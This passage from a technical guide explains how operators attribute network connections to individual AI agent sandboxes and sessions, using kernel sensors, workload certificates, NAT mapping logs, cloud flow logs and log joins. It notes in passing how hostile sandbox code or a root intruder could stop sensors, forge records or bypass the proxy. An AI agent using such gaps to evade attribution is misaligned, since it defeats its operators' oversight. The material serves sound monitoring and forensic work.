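The network attachment doesn't distinguish programs inside the sandbox. To tell them apart, the operator needs a record from the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which opens connections on behalf of processes. Linux's *eBPF* mechanism runs small programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. When a process opens a connection, an eBPF program can record the time, the process ID, the executable's path and the five-tuple. It has to wait until the kernel has chosen the source port to record the full five-tuple. It should read the process ID while the process is making the call, because later events on the same connection, such as an incoming packet, can happen while the kernel is running an unrelated process.

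Linux reuses process IDs, so the record should also include the time the process started. The parent's ID can help trace a command back to the agent, but if the parent exits first, the kernel assigns the child a new parent and that link is lost. A process's *control group* is a more durable identifier. Container software uses control groups to limit the memory and processor time that a group of processes can use, and it normally creates one for each container. A process's children start in the same group and stay there unless a program with enough rights moves them.

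In the invented fleet, a kernel sensor might record the library download like this:

```
time=2026-10-05T12:14:07.398Z pid=8812 started=12:14:06.950Z
program=/usr/bin/python3 cgroup=s-4127/sub-2
from=192.168.0.2:41822 to=10.20.0.1:8080
```

The destination is the egress proxy, because the process connected to the proxy and not to the registry. The operator has to match source port 41822 with the proxy's log to find out what the process requested.

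The `cgroup` field could distinguish the two sub-agents in the earlier example, which ran the same download in the same second. If the agent's software starts each sub-agent's commands in a separate control group, the two connections have different groups. If it uses one group for everything, the operator can still match process IDs with a log of the commands, provided the software recorded those IDs. Neither method works when the commands download through a shared helper, such as a local package cache, because the kernel record then identifies the helper. Only the helper's own log could identify the sub-agent.

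The more strongly a platform isolates its sandboxes, the fewer of these records the host can collect. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so one sensor covers all of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a sensor on the host would detect only the program that runs the virtual machine. Docker, for example, notes that processes inside its sandboxes are invisible to the host. gVisor causes a similar problem because it has its own network stack.

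The operator could put the sensor inside the virtual machine, but Docker gives the agent administrative rights there, so hostile code could stop the sensor or make it produce false records. Records from inside the sandbox are good enough for finding out which of two well-behaved sub-agents downloaded a file. In an attack investigation, they need to be corroborated by records that the sandbox couldn't alter.

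### Root access on the host

Someone with root access on the host can falsify nearly all of the evidence described so far. They can remove the kernel sensor, change firewall rules, edit the assignment record if it is on that machine, or attach a sandbox to a different interface. They can also open a connection through a sandbox's attachment. Firecracker's guide uses `ip netns exec fc0` to run a program inside clone 0's namespace. An intruder could open a connection the same way, and a log based on interfaces would attribute it to clone 0. The source address would differ from the clone address, but the intruder could add a rule to change it.

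V7's guarantees therefore depend on agents not having such rights. simedw assumes that the sandbox is unprivileged, can't use the host's network directly and can't modify the host's firewall.

An operator can limit the damage by sending records to another machine as soon as the host creates them. An intruder can't change records already sent, although anything the host sends after the break-in is suspect. A proxy on a separate machine gives the operator a second record of the same connections. The proxy receives source addresses from the compromised host, so its record shows that a connection took place but doesn't prove which of that host's sandboxes opened it.

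### Certificates for programs

With *workload identity*, running programs (workloads) identify themselves with certificates. The most widely used standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which defines the format of the names and of the certificates that contain them. SPIRE is software that issues the certificates.

SPIRE has a central server and a background program on each host. The background program's official name is the SPIRE agent, although it has nothing to do with AI agents, so "daemon" is less confusing. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a program gets its certificate:

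1. The daemon proves which machine it is running on. On AWS, it typically sends the server an identity document from AWS, and the server checks the document with AWS.
2. The server sends the daemon the *registration entries* for that machine. Each entry pairs a name with the properties, called *selectors*, that a program must have to receive it.
3. The daemon asks the server to sign certificates for those names and stores them.
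4. A program connects to the daemon through a local socket and asks for its identity. It doesn't present a password. The daemon gets the caller's process ID from the kernel.
5. The daemon looks up the process's properties, such as its user ID, file path or Kubernetes service account, compares them with the selectors, and returns the matching certificate.

The first step is *node attestation*, and the last two are *workload attestation*. Evertrust, which sells certificate-management software, says the kernel also supplies the caller's user and group IDs, and that SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default.

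The program can then use *mutual TLS* to connect to the egress proxy. In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also sends a certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. The proxy checks the signature, the expiry time and the SPIRE server's signature on the certificate. It reads the name from the certificate and logs it with the CONNECT request that follows:

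```
opened=2026-10-05T12:14:07.412Z client=10.20.0.57:41822
peer=spiffe://fleet.example/session/s-4127 cert_serial=7c19e2
method=CONNECT target=registry.example:443 decision=allow
```

The private key never crosses the network, so someone who records the traffic can't reuse the identity, whereas they could reuse a proxy token sent without encryption. But code inside the sandbox can open connections under the same name if it can read the key or ask the daemon for a certificate as the same user. The name stays the same when SPIRE renews the certificate, so the certificate's serial number is worth logging for the same reason as a token's `jti`.

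Virtual machines complicate workload attestation. A daemon on the host can't inspect the processes inside a virtual machine. A daemon inside it can, but relies on a kernel that the agent may control. Alternatively, a trusted program on the host can hold the certificate and its private key, and connect to the proxy on the sandbox's behalf. This keeps the key away from the agent, but the sandbox's name then comes from the network attachment, and the certificate only carries it securely to the proxy.

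Snapshots can duplicate certificates as well as addresses. AWS's *Working with snapshots* explains that a snapshot of one of its small virtual machines captures the memory of every running process and all the files written during the build. If a program had obtained its certificate and key before the snapshot, every clone would start with the same ones, and the proxy would log all the clones under one name. The platform should therefore request the certificate after it starts the clone and assigns it to a session.

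The daemon also stores the certificates for every workload on its host, so someone with root access there could take them all. The server sends each daemon only the entries it is authorised to have, so that person could not get the identities of sandboxes on other hosts.

### A service name or a session name

A valid certificate can still be useless for attribution if its name is too general. Compare two names that SPIRE could issue in the invented fleet:

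```
spiffe://fleet.example/service/coding-agent
spiffe://fleet.example/session/s-4127
```

With the first name, all 400 sandboxes present the same identity. The proxy would log about 200 connections a second from `coding-agent`, each with a valid signature, and an investigator would know only that one of the fleet's sandboxes was responsible. The second name uses the same cryptography but lets the investigator identify the session from a single log entry.

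General names are common because SPIFFE was developed around ordinary services, whose copies are interchangeable. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, an article from the networking company Solo.io, explains that in Kubernetes, a system for running containers, the certificate's name usually comes from a service account. Every copy of a program that uses the account gets the same name. In the article's example, four copies of a trading agent share `spiffe://acme-bank.com/ns/trading/sa/trading-agent-sa`. The copies can behave differently because each has a different history and context, so an auditor can't tell from the certificate which one bought cryptocurrency at 3 a.m.

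The article proposes adding an instance number, such as `/instance/001`, to the name. This distinguishes the four copies, but an instance that serves one session after another still needs an assignment record. Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral* argues for giving each mission a new identity that expires when the mission ends.

Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) gives the main argument against such specific certificates. SPIRE manages certificates for long-lived programs that operators register when they deploy them. Users log in and out all day, and registering each login would not fit that model. In Red Hat's demonstration, the certificates identify only services, and a signed token identifies the agent and the user. When the user Alice asks the agent `summarizer-tech` for a document, the service that holds the document receives a certificate naming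 `agent-service` and a token identifying both `summarizer-tech` and Alice.

Red Hat's objection concerns users, but it would also apply to sessions. In the invented fleet, hour-long sessions would require about 400 new registration entries an hour, or one every nine seconds. That rate seems manageable, but the delay in delivering entries could be more of a problem, because each entry has to reach the right host before the session opens its first connection. When the session ends, the operator would also have to delete the entry and wipe the key, because the certificate can still be valid.

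A service certificate may be enough for a platform that already issues a token to each session. The certificate proves that the connection comes from one of the platform's own sandboxes, and the token identifies the session. The token in Red Hat's example contains no session identifier, so if Alice ran the same agent twice at once, both runs would present the same two names.

### Current agent identity products and standards

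Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes SPIFFE names for the agents it hosts. Each name is the path of the deployed agent and ends in, for example, `reasoningEngines/my-test-agent`. Each agent gets a certificate that lasts 24 hours and uses mutual TLS to connect to Google's services. If a customer deletes an agent and deploys an identical one under the same display name, the new agent gets a different identifier. The customer can therefore tell the two deployments apart in the logs, provided they remember which identifier belonged to which.

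The identity recorded in Google Cloud's agent logs isn't enough to tell two sessions apart. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, the logs identify both the agent and the user when the agent acts on a user's behalf, but only the agent when it acts on its own authority. If one deployed agent ran 400 sessions on its own authority, all of them would have the same identity in the logs. The logs also cover only access to Google Cloud resources, not every connection to the wider internet.

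Lens makes software for managing Kubernetes clusters. Its *Credential Bindings* describes a proxy that passes agent identities to other systems. For AWS, the proxy obtains temporary credentials and labels them with the agent, organisation, project and connection. AWS's activity log includes these labels, so an administrator can distinguish agents that share one AWS role. For Kubernetes, the proxy makes requests as `agent:<name>`. Neither the AWS labels nor the Kubernetes name contains a session identifier.

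| Identity | What it contains | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat's certificate | A service name | Services |
| Red Hat's token | An agent name and a user | Named agents and their users |
| Google Cloud's certificate | The path of a deployed agent | Deployed agents |
| Lens' AWS labels | Agent, organisation, project and connection | Agents that share a role |

Microsoft's equivalent, Entra Agent ID, dates from May 2025. It gives agents their own identities in a company's directory and creates those identities from shared blueprints, so an administrator can distinguish a type of agent from an individual agent. Its sign-in records cover requests for access, not the connections that a sandbox opens. If an agent used one identity for many sessions, its own logs would need a separate identifier for each session.

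Standards bodies have not settled on a level of detail either. WIMSE, an IETF working group on workload identity, uses names in the same general format as SPIFFE's and lets operators decide what each name covers. Some recent IETF drafts on authenticating AI agents treat an agent as another kind of workload and so leave the same choice open. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on a proposed project about identity and authorisation for software agents, but the proposal does not define a network log format. An operator who wants logs to identify sessions therefore has to put the session identifier in the certificate's name or in a token beside it.

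## NAT port mapping logs

An operator can trace the address and port in a complaint from outside the platform to a sandbox only if it logged the NAT's port mapping or assigned ports by a reversible rule, because the complaint contains no proxy token or workload certificate.

Internet providers developed most of the techniques for logging NAT port mappings. They ran short of IPv4 addresses and put many households behind one public address, an arrangement known as *carrier-grade NAT*. *Common Requirements for Carrier-Grade NATs (CGNs)* (Perreault, Yamagata and colleagues, 2013) explains that the name refers to the NAT's location, not its quality. The "subscribers" in that paper correspond to an agent platform's sandboxes, although a household usually keeps its inside address for much longer than a sandbox exists.

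### How a mapping starts and ends

Suppose for now that the invented fleet has no proxy. The sandbox at 10.20.0.57 opens a connection from port 41822 to the registry at 198.51.100.20:443. The NAT has no mapping for this connection yet, so it assigns outside port 10300 and translates the connection's source to 203.0.113.10:10300.

NATs assign ports in different ways. Linux normally keeps the client's source port if it is free. Azure's NAT gateway assigns an available port at random, according to Microsoft. Some carrier NATs reserve a block of ports for each subscriber and assign ports from that block.

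An investigator may need the destination as well as the outside port to identify a mapping. A carrier NAT that follows the IETF's rules gives each outside port to only one inside address and port at a time. On Linux and Azure, however, two sandboxes can use outside port 10300 simultaneously if they connect to different servers, because the NAT distinguishes the replies by which server sent them.

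With TCP, the NAT can detect the packets that close a connection. Linux then keeps the mapping for another two minutes by default, in case late packets arrive. UDP has no closing packets, so the NAT deletes a mapping after a period of silence. TCP connections that nobody closed also time out this way, after five days by default on Linux and four minutes on Azure, which customers can raise to 120 minutes, according to Microsoft.

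The NAT can then give the port to a different sandbox. Perreault and colleagues recommend waiting at least 120 seconds first, so that packets from the old connection can't reach the port's new user. They allow immediate reuse if the NAT tracks TCP connections, or if the port always belongs to the same internal address. Faster reuse makes a small clock error more likely to lead an investigator to the wrong sandbox.

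If no port is free, the NAT must drop the new connection's first packet, and it must not delete an existing mapping to make room. The destination never receives the packet, so it has no record of the attempt.

### What to record

For the connection above, a complete record would contain:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Outside address and port | 203.0.113.10:10300 | Matches the complaint |
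| Inside address and port | 10.20.0.57:41822 | Leads to the sandbox and perhaps the process |
| Protocol | TCP | TCP and UDP can use the same port number at once |
| Destination | 198.51.100.20:443 | Separates connections that share an outside port |
| Creation time | 12:14:07.398 | Start of the mapping |
| Deletion time | 12:16:09.020 | End of the mapping |

Deletion times prevent a serious mistake when a record is lost. Suppose a log has only creation times and the record for 12:14:07 is missing. An investigator who looks for the last sandbox to receive port 10300 before that time will find an earlier one, perhaps from 12:09, and blame the wrong session. If the log also shows that the earlier mapping ended at 12:11, the investigator knows that a record is missing.

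Perreault and colleagues give a shorter list: the protocol, a subscriber identifier, the external address and port, and a timestamp. They offer it for information and do not require any NAT to keep such a log. They recommend that a NAT not log destinations without an administrative reason, because doing so harms privacy and makes the log bigger. They assume that servers log the client's source port, as Durand and colleagues recommend in *Internet-Facing Server Logging* (2011), and accept that it can be reasonable to log destinations when a server does not.

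An agent platform has more reason to log destinations than an internet provider does. Its NAT may use the same port for several destinations, as Linux and Azure do. The platform may also already log destinations at its proxy, so omitting them from the NAT log would add little privacy.

The IETF has a standard format for these records. Sivakumar and Penno (2017), in *IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Information Elements for Logging NAT Events*, define numbered events that a NAT sends to a log collector. The most useful ones for attribution, when both sides use IPv4, are:

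| Event numbers | Event | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Session create and delete | One connection |
| 8 and 9 | BIB create and delete | One mapping, whatever the destination |
| 16 and 17 | Port block allocation and de-allocation | A range of ports for one inside address |
| 12 | Ports exhausted | An outside address with no free ports |

"Session" here means a single connection, the narrow sense used in the NAT literature. The Binding Information Base (BIB) is the NAT's table of mappings. If an operator leaves destinations out of the logs, a session record contains the same information as a BIB record, so the NAT should send only one of them.

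A log that follows the standard may still not be useful. Session records must include the protocol and both source ports, but in BIB records these fields are optional. A BIB record without ports would show only that 10.20.0.57 had some mapping on 203.0.113.10, and all 400 sandboxes have one. The standard's sample record is also a poor model because it omits the protocol and uses event number 1, which the standard marks as historic and tells implementers to avoid. For port blocks, the text requires the last port of the range, but the table makes it optional. Operators should log it, because otherwise they have to get the block's size from old configuration files.

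If several sandboxes have the same inside address, the record also needs one of the standard's optional network identifiers to tell them apart.

### Connection records, block records and calculated mappings

The most direct method is to log every connection. An investigator searches for outside port 10300 at 12:14:07 and finds 10.20.0.57, port 41822.

The second method is to give each sandbox a block of ports and log only the block. A record might list 10.20.0.57 with ports 10201 to 10361 from 12:00:00 to 12:47:05. Port 10300 is in that range, so the investigator can identify the same sandbox from this one record, however many connections the sandbox opened.

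The third method needs no log of mappings. *Deterministic Address Mapping to Reduce Logging in Carrier-Grade NAT Deployments* (Donley, Grundemann and colleagues, 2014) describes a NAT that assigns ports by a fixed formula. One function maps an inside address to an outside address and a range of ports, and another maps an outside address and port back to the inside address.

In the invented fleet, the platform has 400 *slots*, numbered from 0, and each slot holds one sandbox at a time. The first 1,024 port numbers are reserved, which leaves ports 1,024 to 65,535, or 64,512 ports. Dividing these by 400 and rounding down gives each slot 161 ports, with 112 left over. To find the slot for outside port 10,300, the investigator calculates:

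```
slot = floor((outside port - 1,024) / 161)
     = floor((10,300 - 1,024) / 161)
     = floor(57.6)
     = 57
```

Slot 57 has ports 10,201 to 10,361 and the inside address 10.20.0.57. The calculation identifies only the slot and its address. If sandboxes last ten minutes, slot 57 has 144 occupants a day, so the investigator still needs a *lease record* with times, such as the scheduler's assignment record, to identify the sandbox. Donley and colleagues include the same step for households, where the provider checks the calculated address against its records of who held it.

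The operator also needs a history of the formula's settings. If the platform had expanded from 400 slots to 500 since the incident, each slot would now have 129 ports. The same calculation for port 10,300 would then give slot 71, and the operator could not tell from the result that it was wrong. Donley and colleagues therefore require operators to log the settings whenever they change, and recommend also logging them once a day.

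Their version can also handle a subscriber who needs more ports than the formula allows. In their example, 14 inside addresses share one outside address, and each inside address gets 4,032 ports. The remaining ports go into a shared pool. When the second subscriber uses up its allocation, it borrows ten blocks of 100 ports from the pool, and the NAT logs each block. If a complaint names port 2001, the operator can use the formula alone to identify the first subscriber. Port 58204 is in the pool, so the operator has to search the log.

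Block records and formulas provide weaker evidence than connection records. Neither gives the inside port, 41822, so an investigator can't match the connection with a kernel sensor's record to find the process that opened it. They also don't prove that a connection occurred. The formula gives slot 57 for any complaint about port 10,300, even if the complainant mistyped the port or invented the incident.

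### How much there is to store

The fleet opens 200 connections a second, or 17.28 million a day. With ten-minute sandboxes, each of the 400 slots has 144 leases a day, so there are 57,600 lease records. Donley and colleagues measured carrier NAT log messages at roughly 150 bytes each. At that size, the daily volumes would be:

| Records | Number a day | Size a day |
|---|---|---|
| One per connection, at creation | 17,280,000 | 2.6 GB |
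| Two per connection, at creation and deletion | 34,560,000 | 5.2 GB |
| Two per sandbox, when it gets and gives up a port block | 115,200 | 17 MB |
| One per lease | 57,600 | 8.6 MB |

Every method requires the lease records. With calculated mappings, the operator needs only these and the history of the settings. Connection records outnumber lease records 300 to 1, even without counting deletions. A platform that assigns a port block when it starts a sandbox could write the range into the lease record instead of keeping separate block records.

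The record format also greatly affects log size. The mandatory fields in the IETF's record for a connection total 22 bytes. At one binary record per connection, the log would take about 380 MB a day, not counting the headers of the messages that carry the records. Adding the destination would bring each record to 34 bytes.

Donley and colleagues were worried about much larger networks. They estimated that a household opens about 33,000 connections a day, so a provider with a million subscribers would produce around 150 terabytes of logs a month. The invented fleet has only 400 slots, each opening 43,200 connections a day. Storing a few gigabytes of logs a day is cheap compared with running 400 sandboxes, so this fleet should probably log every connection. A platform with hundreds of thousands of sandboxes would have more reason to use port blocks.

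### What a fixed block costs

A sandbox with a fixed block of 161 ports can have at most 161 simultaneous connections to one destination. If the NAT allows connections to different destinations to share a port, the sandbox can use the same 161 ports for each destination. Otherwise, the limit applies to all of its connections combined.

The limit is easier to reach than it seems, because closed connections can continue to occupy ports. Suppose the NAT keeps each mapping for two minutes after the connection closes. A sandbox that opens one connection every two seconds then occupies about 60 ports at any moment, of which about six are for the registry. That average is within the limit, but if an agent installs a large project and opens 200 short connections to the registry within two minutes, the last 39 will fail, even if the other 399 sandboxes are idle.

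A shared pool avoids this because any sandbox can use any free port. According to Microsoft, Azure's NAT gateway has 64,512 ports for each public address and supports up to 50,000 simultaneous connections from that address to one destination. Alternatively, the operator could keep fixed blocks and add public addresses. With four addresses, each address would have 100 slots of 645 ports.

A fixed block also makes ports easier to guess. To insert forged packets into a connection, an attacker has to know its source port, among other things. An attacker who knows the formula and the slot has only 161 ports to try instead of 64,512. Donley and colleagues warn that someone who worked out the formula could target a particular subscriber, or forge traffic that appears to come from one. Outsiders could also link a subscriber's connections, because they all come from the same narrow range.

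Donley and colleagues recommend choosing ports at random within each block, but this doesn't hide the block. One of the formulas they list is cryptographic and scatters a subscriber's ports. An operator who uses it has to keep the key for as long as complaints might arrive, because they can't trace a port back to a subscriber without it. Perreault and colleagues want a NAT to use its ports fully, produce small logs and make ports hard to guess, but they note that optimising for one of these makes another worse.

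### Getting the records on Linux

Linux does its translation with *connection tracking*, a table in the kernel with an entry for every current connection. The kernel can notify other programs when it creates or deletes an entry. The `conntrack` command prints these events, and a logging program such as `ulogd` can store them. For the example connection, the command `conntrack -E -e NEW,DESTROY -o timestamp` would print something like this (two events, spread over several lines):

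```
[1791202447.398112] [NEW] tcp 6 120 SYN_SENT
  src=10.20.0.57 dst=198.51.100.20 sport=41822 dport=443 [UNREPLIED]
  src=198.51.100.20 dst=203.0.113.10 sport=443 dport=10300

[1791202569.020377] [DESTROY] tcp 6
  src=10.20.0.57 dst=198.51.100.20 sport=41822 dport=443
  src=198.51.100.20 dst=203.0.113.10 sport=443 dport=10300 [ASSURED]
```

Each event starts with the time and describes the connection with two sets of addresses and ports. The first set is what the sandbox sent. The second is the set a reply should carry, so its destination, 203.0.113.10 port 10300, is the translated address and port. The second event comes about two minutes after the first because the connection closed within two seconds and the kernel then kept the entry for two minutes before deleting it. An investigator who took the deletion time as the end of the connection would place the end about two minutes too late.

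The events contain every field a complete record needs, and Linux does not sample them, but it can lose them. The kernel puts events in a buffer, and if the logging program reads too slowly, the buffer fills up and the kernel discards the excess. The program receives an error when this happens, but the error does not identify the missing events. The invented fleet would produce only about 400 events a second, which one machine should handle easily, though a larger buffer would help with bursts. The program also misses events from before it starts, so it should first copy the existing table.

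Linux keeps a separate table for each network namespace. On a host where every clone has its own namespace and its own translation rule, a program that listens only in the main namespace won't receive the events for those rules. Its records will show the clone addresses but not the addresses inside the virtual machines.

An operator can also create fixed blocks on Linux with one translation rule per slot and protocol. The TCP rule for slot 57 would translate connections from 10.20.0.57 to ports 10201–10361 on 203.0.113.10.

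### What the cloud providers log

Many platforms use a cloud provider's NAT service and can log only what the provider offers. The three largest providers' logs differ most on the translated port, the field a complaint refers to.

| | Translated port recorded | Times | What can be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Yes | Start of the connection | Entries above a rate limit, and some below it |
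| AWS | Not alongside the inside port | First and last packet in each interval | Records that AWS skips |
| Azure | No | One-minute windows | Connections that were never established |

Google Cloud's record is the most complete. According to Google Cloud's *Logs and metrics*, each entry contains the internal address and port, the NAT's address and port, the destination and the protocol. It also identifies the virtual machine, and therefore the sandbox if each sandbox runs on its own machine. The service logs when TCP and UDP connections start, but not when they end. It also logs packets it drops because no port is free.

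The logs can be missing entries. Each virtual machine can generate only 50 to 100 entries a second per virtual processor. If all of the fleet's 200 connections a second came from one machine with two virtual processors, its limit would be 100 to 200 entries a second, and up to half of the connections could go unlogged. Filtered-out events still count towards the limit, so filtering doesn't help much. Google Cloud also warns that entries can be missing below the limit, and that customers must not treat a missing entry as proof that nothing happened.

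In *CloudNAT connection logging doesn't show post-NAT outgoing port number?*, a Google Cloud customer called jogu questions whether the logged NAT port is correct. The post describes a February 2024 entry with NAT port 900, although Google's documentation rules out outgoing ports below 1024. A single forum post can't establish whether the problem was general. An operator can check by connecting to their own server and comparing the source port in its log with the NAT port in Google's.

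AWS customers can use its general flow logs, but these don't put both sides of a translation in one record. AWS's *Flow log record examples* shows a machine at 10.0.1.5 contacting a server through a NAT gateway. One record shows traffic from 10.0.1.5 to the gateway, with the server as the final destination. Another shows traffic from the gateway to the server, with the gateway's private address, 10.0.0.220, as the source. (With AWS's newer regional gateways, the source is the public address.) AWS's *Flow log records* lists one source port field and no separate field for a translated port. The outgoing record presumably contains the translated port, but the examples leave ports out.

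To connect the two records, an investigator has to compare destinations, times and byte counts. The start time in a record can be up to 60 seconds later than the packet it describes. The fleet opens 20 connections a second to the registry, so in the worst case an outgoing record could match about 1,200 incoming ones. The byte counts might narrow this down, but only if the sandboxes downloaded different files.

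AWS doesn't promise a complete log either. When it can't keep up, it writes a record marked `SKIPDATA`, which can stand for several missing flows. An investigator who sees this marker at least knows that the interval has a gap.

In June 2026, AWS added fields to VPC Flow Logs for tags, the labels that customers attach to their machines and network interfaces. AWS's *How do I use VPC Flow Logs tag and next-hop fields* shows the tags beside the addresses and ports, together with the NAT gateway that handled the traffic. If a platform gave each sandbox its own network interface and tagged it with the session identifier, the inside record would include that identifier. But the new fields don't include the translated port, so the link to the outside record is as weak as before.

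Azure's NAT gateway flow log does not record ports. Microsoft lists its columns as including the source, gateway and destination addresses and counts of packets and bytes. Only the newer StandardV2 gateway offers the log, which collects data in one-minute windows, according to Microsoft's page on NAT gateway flow logs. *Unlock outbound traffic insights with Azure StandardV2 NAT Gateway flow logs* (cozhang, 2026) adds that the log covers only established connections, so a failed attempt leaves no entry. Azure's separate log for the whole virtual network includes ports, but Microsoft specifies that the source port is the virtual machine's, not the gateway's.

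With these logs, a complaint's port number is useless. Each sandbox in the invented fleet contacts the registry about three times a minute, so a search for the registry's address in the right minute would return nearly all 400 sandboxes. The same search could work well for an unusual destination, because the investigator wouldn't need the port if only one sandbox contacted that server in that minute. To identify the sandbox in other cases, the operator would have to run a NAT on Linux or use a proxy's log.

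### When a proxy comes first

The fleet in the earlier sections does have a proxy, and this changes what the NAT can record. For the library download, the mapping log would contain:

```
created=2026-10-05T12:14:07.431Z protocol=tcp
inside=10.30.0.5:52310 outside=203.0.113.10:61044
destination=198.51.100.20:443
```

The inside address in every record is the proxy's, so the log can't identify a sandbox. It adds only the proxy's outgoing port, 52310, which an investigator can look up in the proxy's own log. Connection records are therefore much more valuable than port-block records or a formula for recovering the inside address. Both of those would lead only to 10.30.0.5, the proxy address the operator already knows. Donley and colleagues state that their method isn't designed to find one machine among several that share an inside address.

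Fixed blocks would also stop the fleet from working. If the NAT treated the proxy as one of 400 slots, the proxy would have 161 ports for everyone's traffic. At 20 new connections a second to the registry, with mappings that last two minutes after a connection closes, the proxy would run out of ports in about eight seconds.

Operators can also use the log to detect sandboxes that bypass the proxy. If the firewall forces all traffic through the proxy, 10.30.0.5 should be the only inside address in the log. A record with 10.20.0.57 as its inside address would mean that the sandbox at that address had bypassed the proxy.

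## Joining proxy, NAT and flow records

When a platform has both a proxy and a NAT, no single log contains both the outside port and the session. The operator has to *join* the logs by pairing records from different systems that share a value, such as an address and port. The join starts from an outside flow record, which is any record of the connection that was created beyond the NAT. It might come from a monitoring device on the platform's internet link or from a destination's complaint.

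### The join, step by step

Suppose the outside record describes a TCP connection from 203.0.113.10:61044 to 198.51.100.20:443, between 12:14:07 and 12:14:09 UTC on 5 October 2026. The operator does the following:

1. Correct the record's times for any known clock error, and widen the interval by the error that remains.
2. Search the NAT log for a port mapping that was live during that interval. The key is the outside address and port, the protocol, the destination and the time. The result is 10.30.0.5:52310, which is the proxy.
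3. Search the proxy's log for the outgoing connection. The key is 10.30.0.5:52310, the destination and the time.
4. Collect every request that the proxy sent on that connection. The key is the proxy's identifier for the outgoing connection, together with the name of the proxy instance. Here there is one CONNECT request, logged at 12:14:07.412.
5. Read the session identifier that the proxy copied from the verified token. If the log has only the client's address, the key is that address and the time, and the scheduler's assignment record supplies the session. Here both methods give s-4127.

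On a platform without a proxy, the mapping already contains the sandbox's address, so the operator goes straight from step 2 to the assignment record.

Steps 2 and 3 need the time because ports are reused. Linux picks outgoing ports from a range of 28,232 by default. At the hypothetical fleet's 200 connections a second, an average port on the proxy would serve about 612 connections a day, so port 52310 alone does little to identify a connection.

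The operator should test whether two records overlap in time, not which start times are closest. With *e* as the largest remaining clock error in either direction, a mapping fits the flow if both of these are true:

```
mapping.created <= flow.end + e
mapping.deleted >= flow.start - e
```

Matching records by closest start time can pick the wrong one, because a proxy may open a connection for one session at noon and reuse it for another session's request at two o'clock. If several records fit at any step, the operator should keep all of them for the next step, because choosing the most likely one early makes the final answer look more certain than it is.

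The order of the records can reveal clock errors. In the example, the kernel sensor recorded the connection at 12:14:07.398, the proxy at .412 and the NAT at .431, the order in which the traffic passed them. If the NAT's record came half a second before the kernel sensor's, at least one clock would be wrong, unless the proxy had reused an older connection.

### How many connections fit by chance

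If a complaint lacks the source port, the operator must identify the connection from the destination and time alone. Suppose the fleet's connections to that destination start at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and the right one started within a window of *w* seconds. The number of other connections in the window then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λw, so the chance that there are none is e^(-λw).

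The fleet opens 20 connections a second to the package registry. If the complaint's time may be off by up to one second either way, the window *w* is 2 seconds, and the operator should expect 40 other candidate connections, from about 38 other sandboxes. If the clocks may differ by up to 30 seconds either way, *w* is 60 seconds, and the operator should expect about 1,200 other candidates.

Matching on the source port as well greatly reduces the number of other candidates. If the NAT draws each port at random from 64,512 ports, another connection has a 1 in 64,512 chance of having the same one, so the expected number of other candidates falls from λw to λw / 64,512.

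| | w = 2 seconds | w = 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Other candidates without the port | 40 | 1,200 |
| Chance of none | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Effectively zero |
| Other candidates with the port | 0.0006 | 0.019 |
| Chance of none | 99.94% | 98.2% |

The port matters much less for a rarely visited destination. If the whole fleet contacts a server ten times a day, a 60-second window contains 0.007 other connections on average, so a match made without the port has a 99.3% chance of having no other connection in the window.

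These figures depend on several assumptions, and real fleets break most of them:

- Connections arrive independently. In practice, an installer may open dozens at once, and scheduled jobs often start on the hour. The operator should count the connections actually logged in the window, because the daily average can be far too low.
- The NAT chooses ports evenly from the full range. A Linux NAT that keeps the client's port, where possible, would mostly use the 28,232 ports mentioned above. The 60-second figure then rises from 0.019 to 0.043.
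- The NAT can reuse a port immediately. If it holds each mapping for two minutes after the connection closes, no second connection to the same destination can start from that port within a 60-second window, and the expected number of rivals is zero.
- The true connection is in the window and in the log. If its record is missing, the search might return one wrong candidate that looks like a unique match.

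Reducing clock error also narrows the window. O'Reilly (2018), in *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*, notes that servers don't need to follow a global time standard if they record time consistently, because an investigator can calculate the constant offset and correct for it. The operator could make a test connection from a known session and ask the registry when its server logged it. If the registry's clock is 27 seconds fast, the operator can subtract 27 seconds from its timestamps and return to a narrow window. This works only if the offset was the same during the incident as during the test.

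The timestamps in the two logs may also mark different moments. Sivakumar and Penno describe the timestamp in a NAT record as the time an event occurred in one passage, and as the time the device logged it in another. These times could differ on a busy device.

### One connection, several sessions

Finding the right connection may not identify the session, because a proxy can use one connection for several clients. With *connection pooling*, the proxy keeps outgoing connections open and reuses them for requests from different clients, which saves the time needed to open a new encrypted connection for each request. A proxy can do this when it decrypts traffic or receives plain HTTP. A proxy that only forwards an encrypted tunnel can't mix two clients' requests, because each client has its own encryption with the destination.

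How much connection pooling complicates attribution depends on the HTTP version. *Connection pooling*, a section of the manual for the widely used open-source proxy Envoy, explains that Envoy waits for each request on an HTTP/1.1 connection to finish before sending the next. One flow can therefore contain requests from several sessions, but only one session uses it at a time. With HTTP/2 and HTTP/3, Envoy *multiplexes* requests, sending several at once over the same connection with their data interleaved.

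Envoy opens only one HTTP/2 connection per pool if nothing limits the number of requests on a connection. Each worker thread has its own pools, so an Envoy with four threads might need only four connections to the registry. The NAT log would then contain four long-lived mappings instead of 1.7 million short-lived ones a day, and each mapping would carry traffic from a large part of the fleet.

Here is a smaller example. Three sessions share one HTTP/2 connection to the registry, and the proxy logs these requests:

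| Session | Request | Start | End | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-4127 | Download a library | 12:20:00 | 12:20:04 | 1 KB | 2,400 KB |
| s-4133 | Download an index | 12:20:01 | 12:20:02 | 1 KB | 60 KB |
| s-4140 | Upload a package | 12:20:03 | 12:20:21 | 5,000 KB | 2 KB |

The outside flow record shows a single connection that sent 5,235 KB. If the operator attributes the flow to the session that opened it, the whole upload is assigned to s-4127, which sent 1 KB. Dividing the bytes equally assigns 1,745 KB to each session, which is wrong for all three. The operator can divide them correctly using the proxy's log, which records 5,000 KB for s-4140 and 1 KB for each of the others. The remaining 233 KB or so consists of packet headers, encryption and acknowledgements, and belongs to the connection as a whole.

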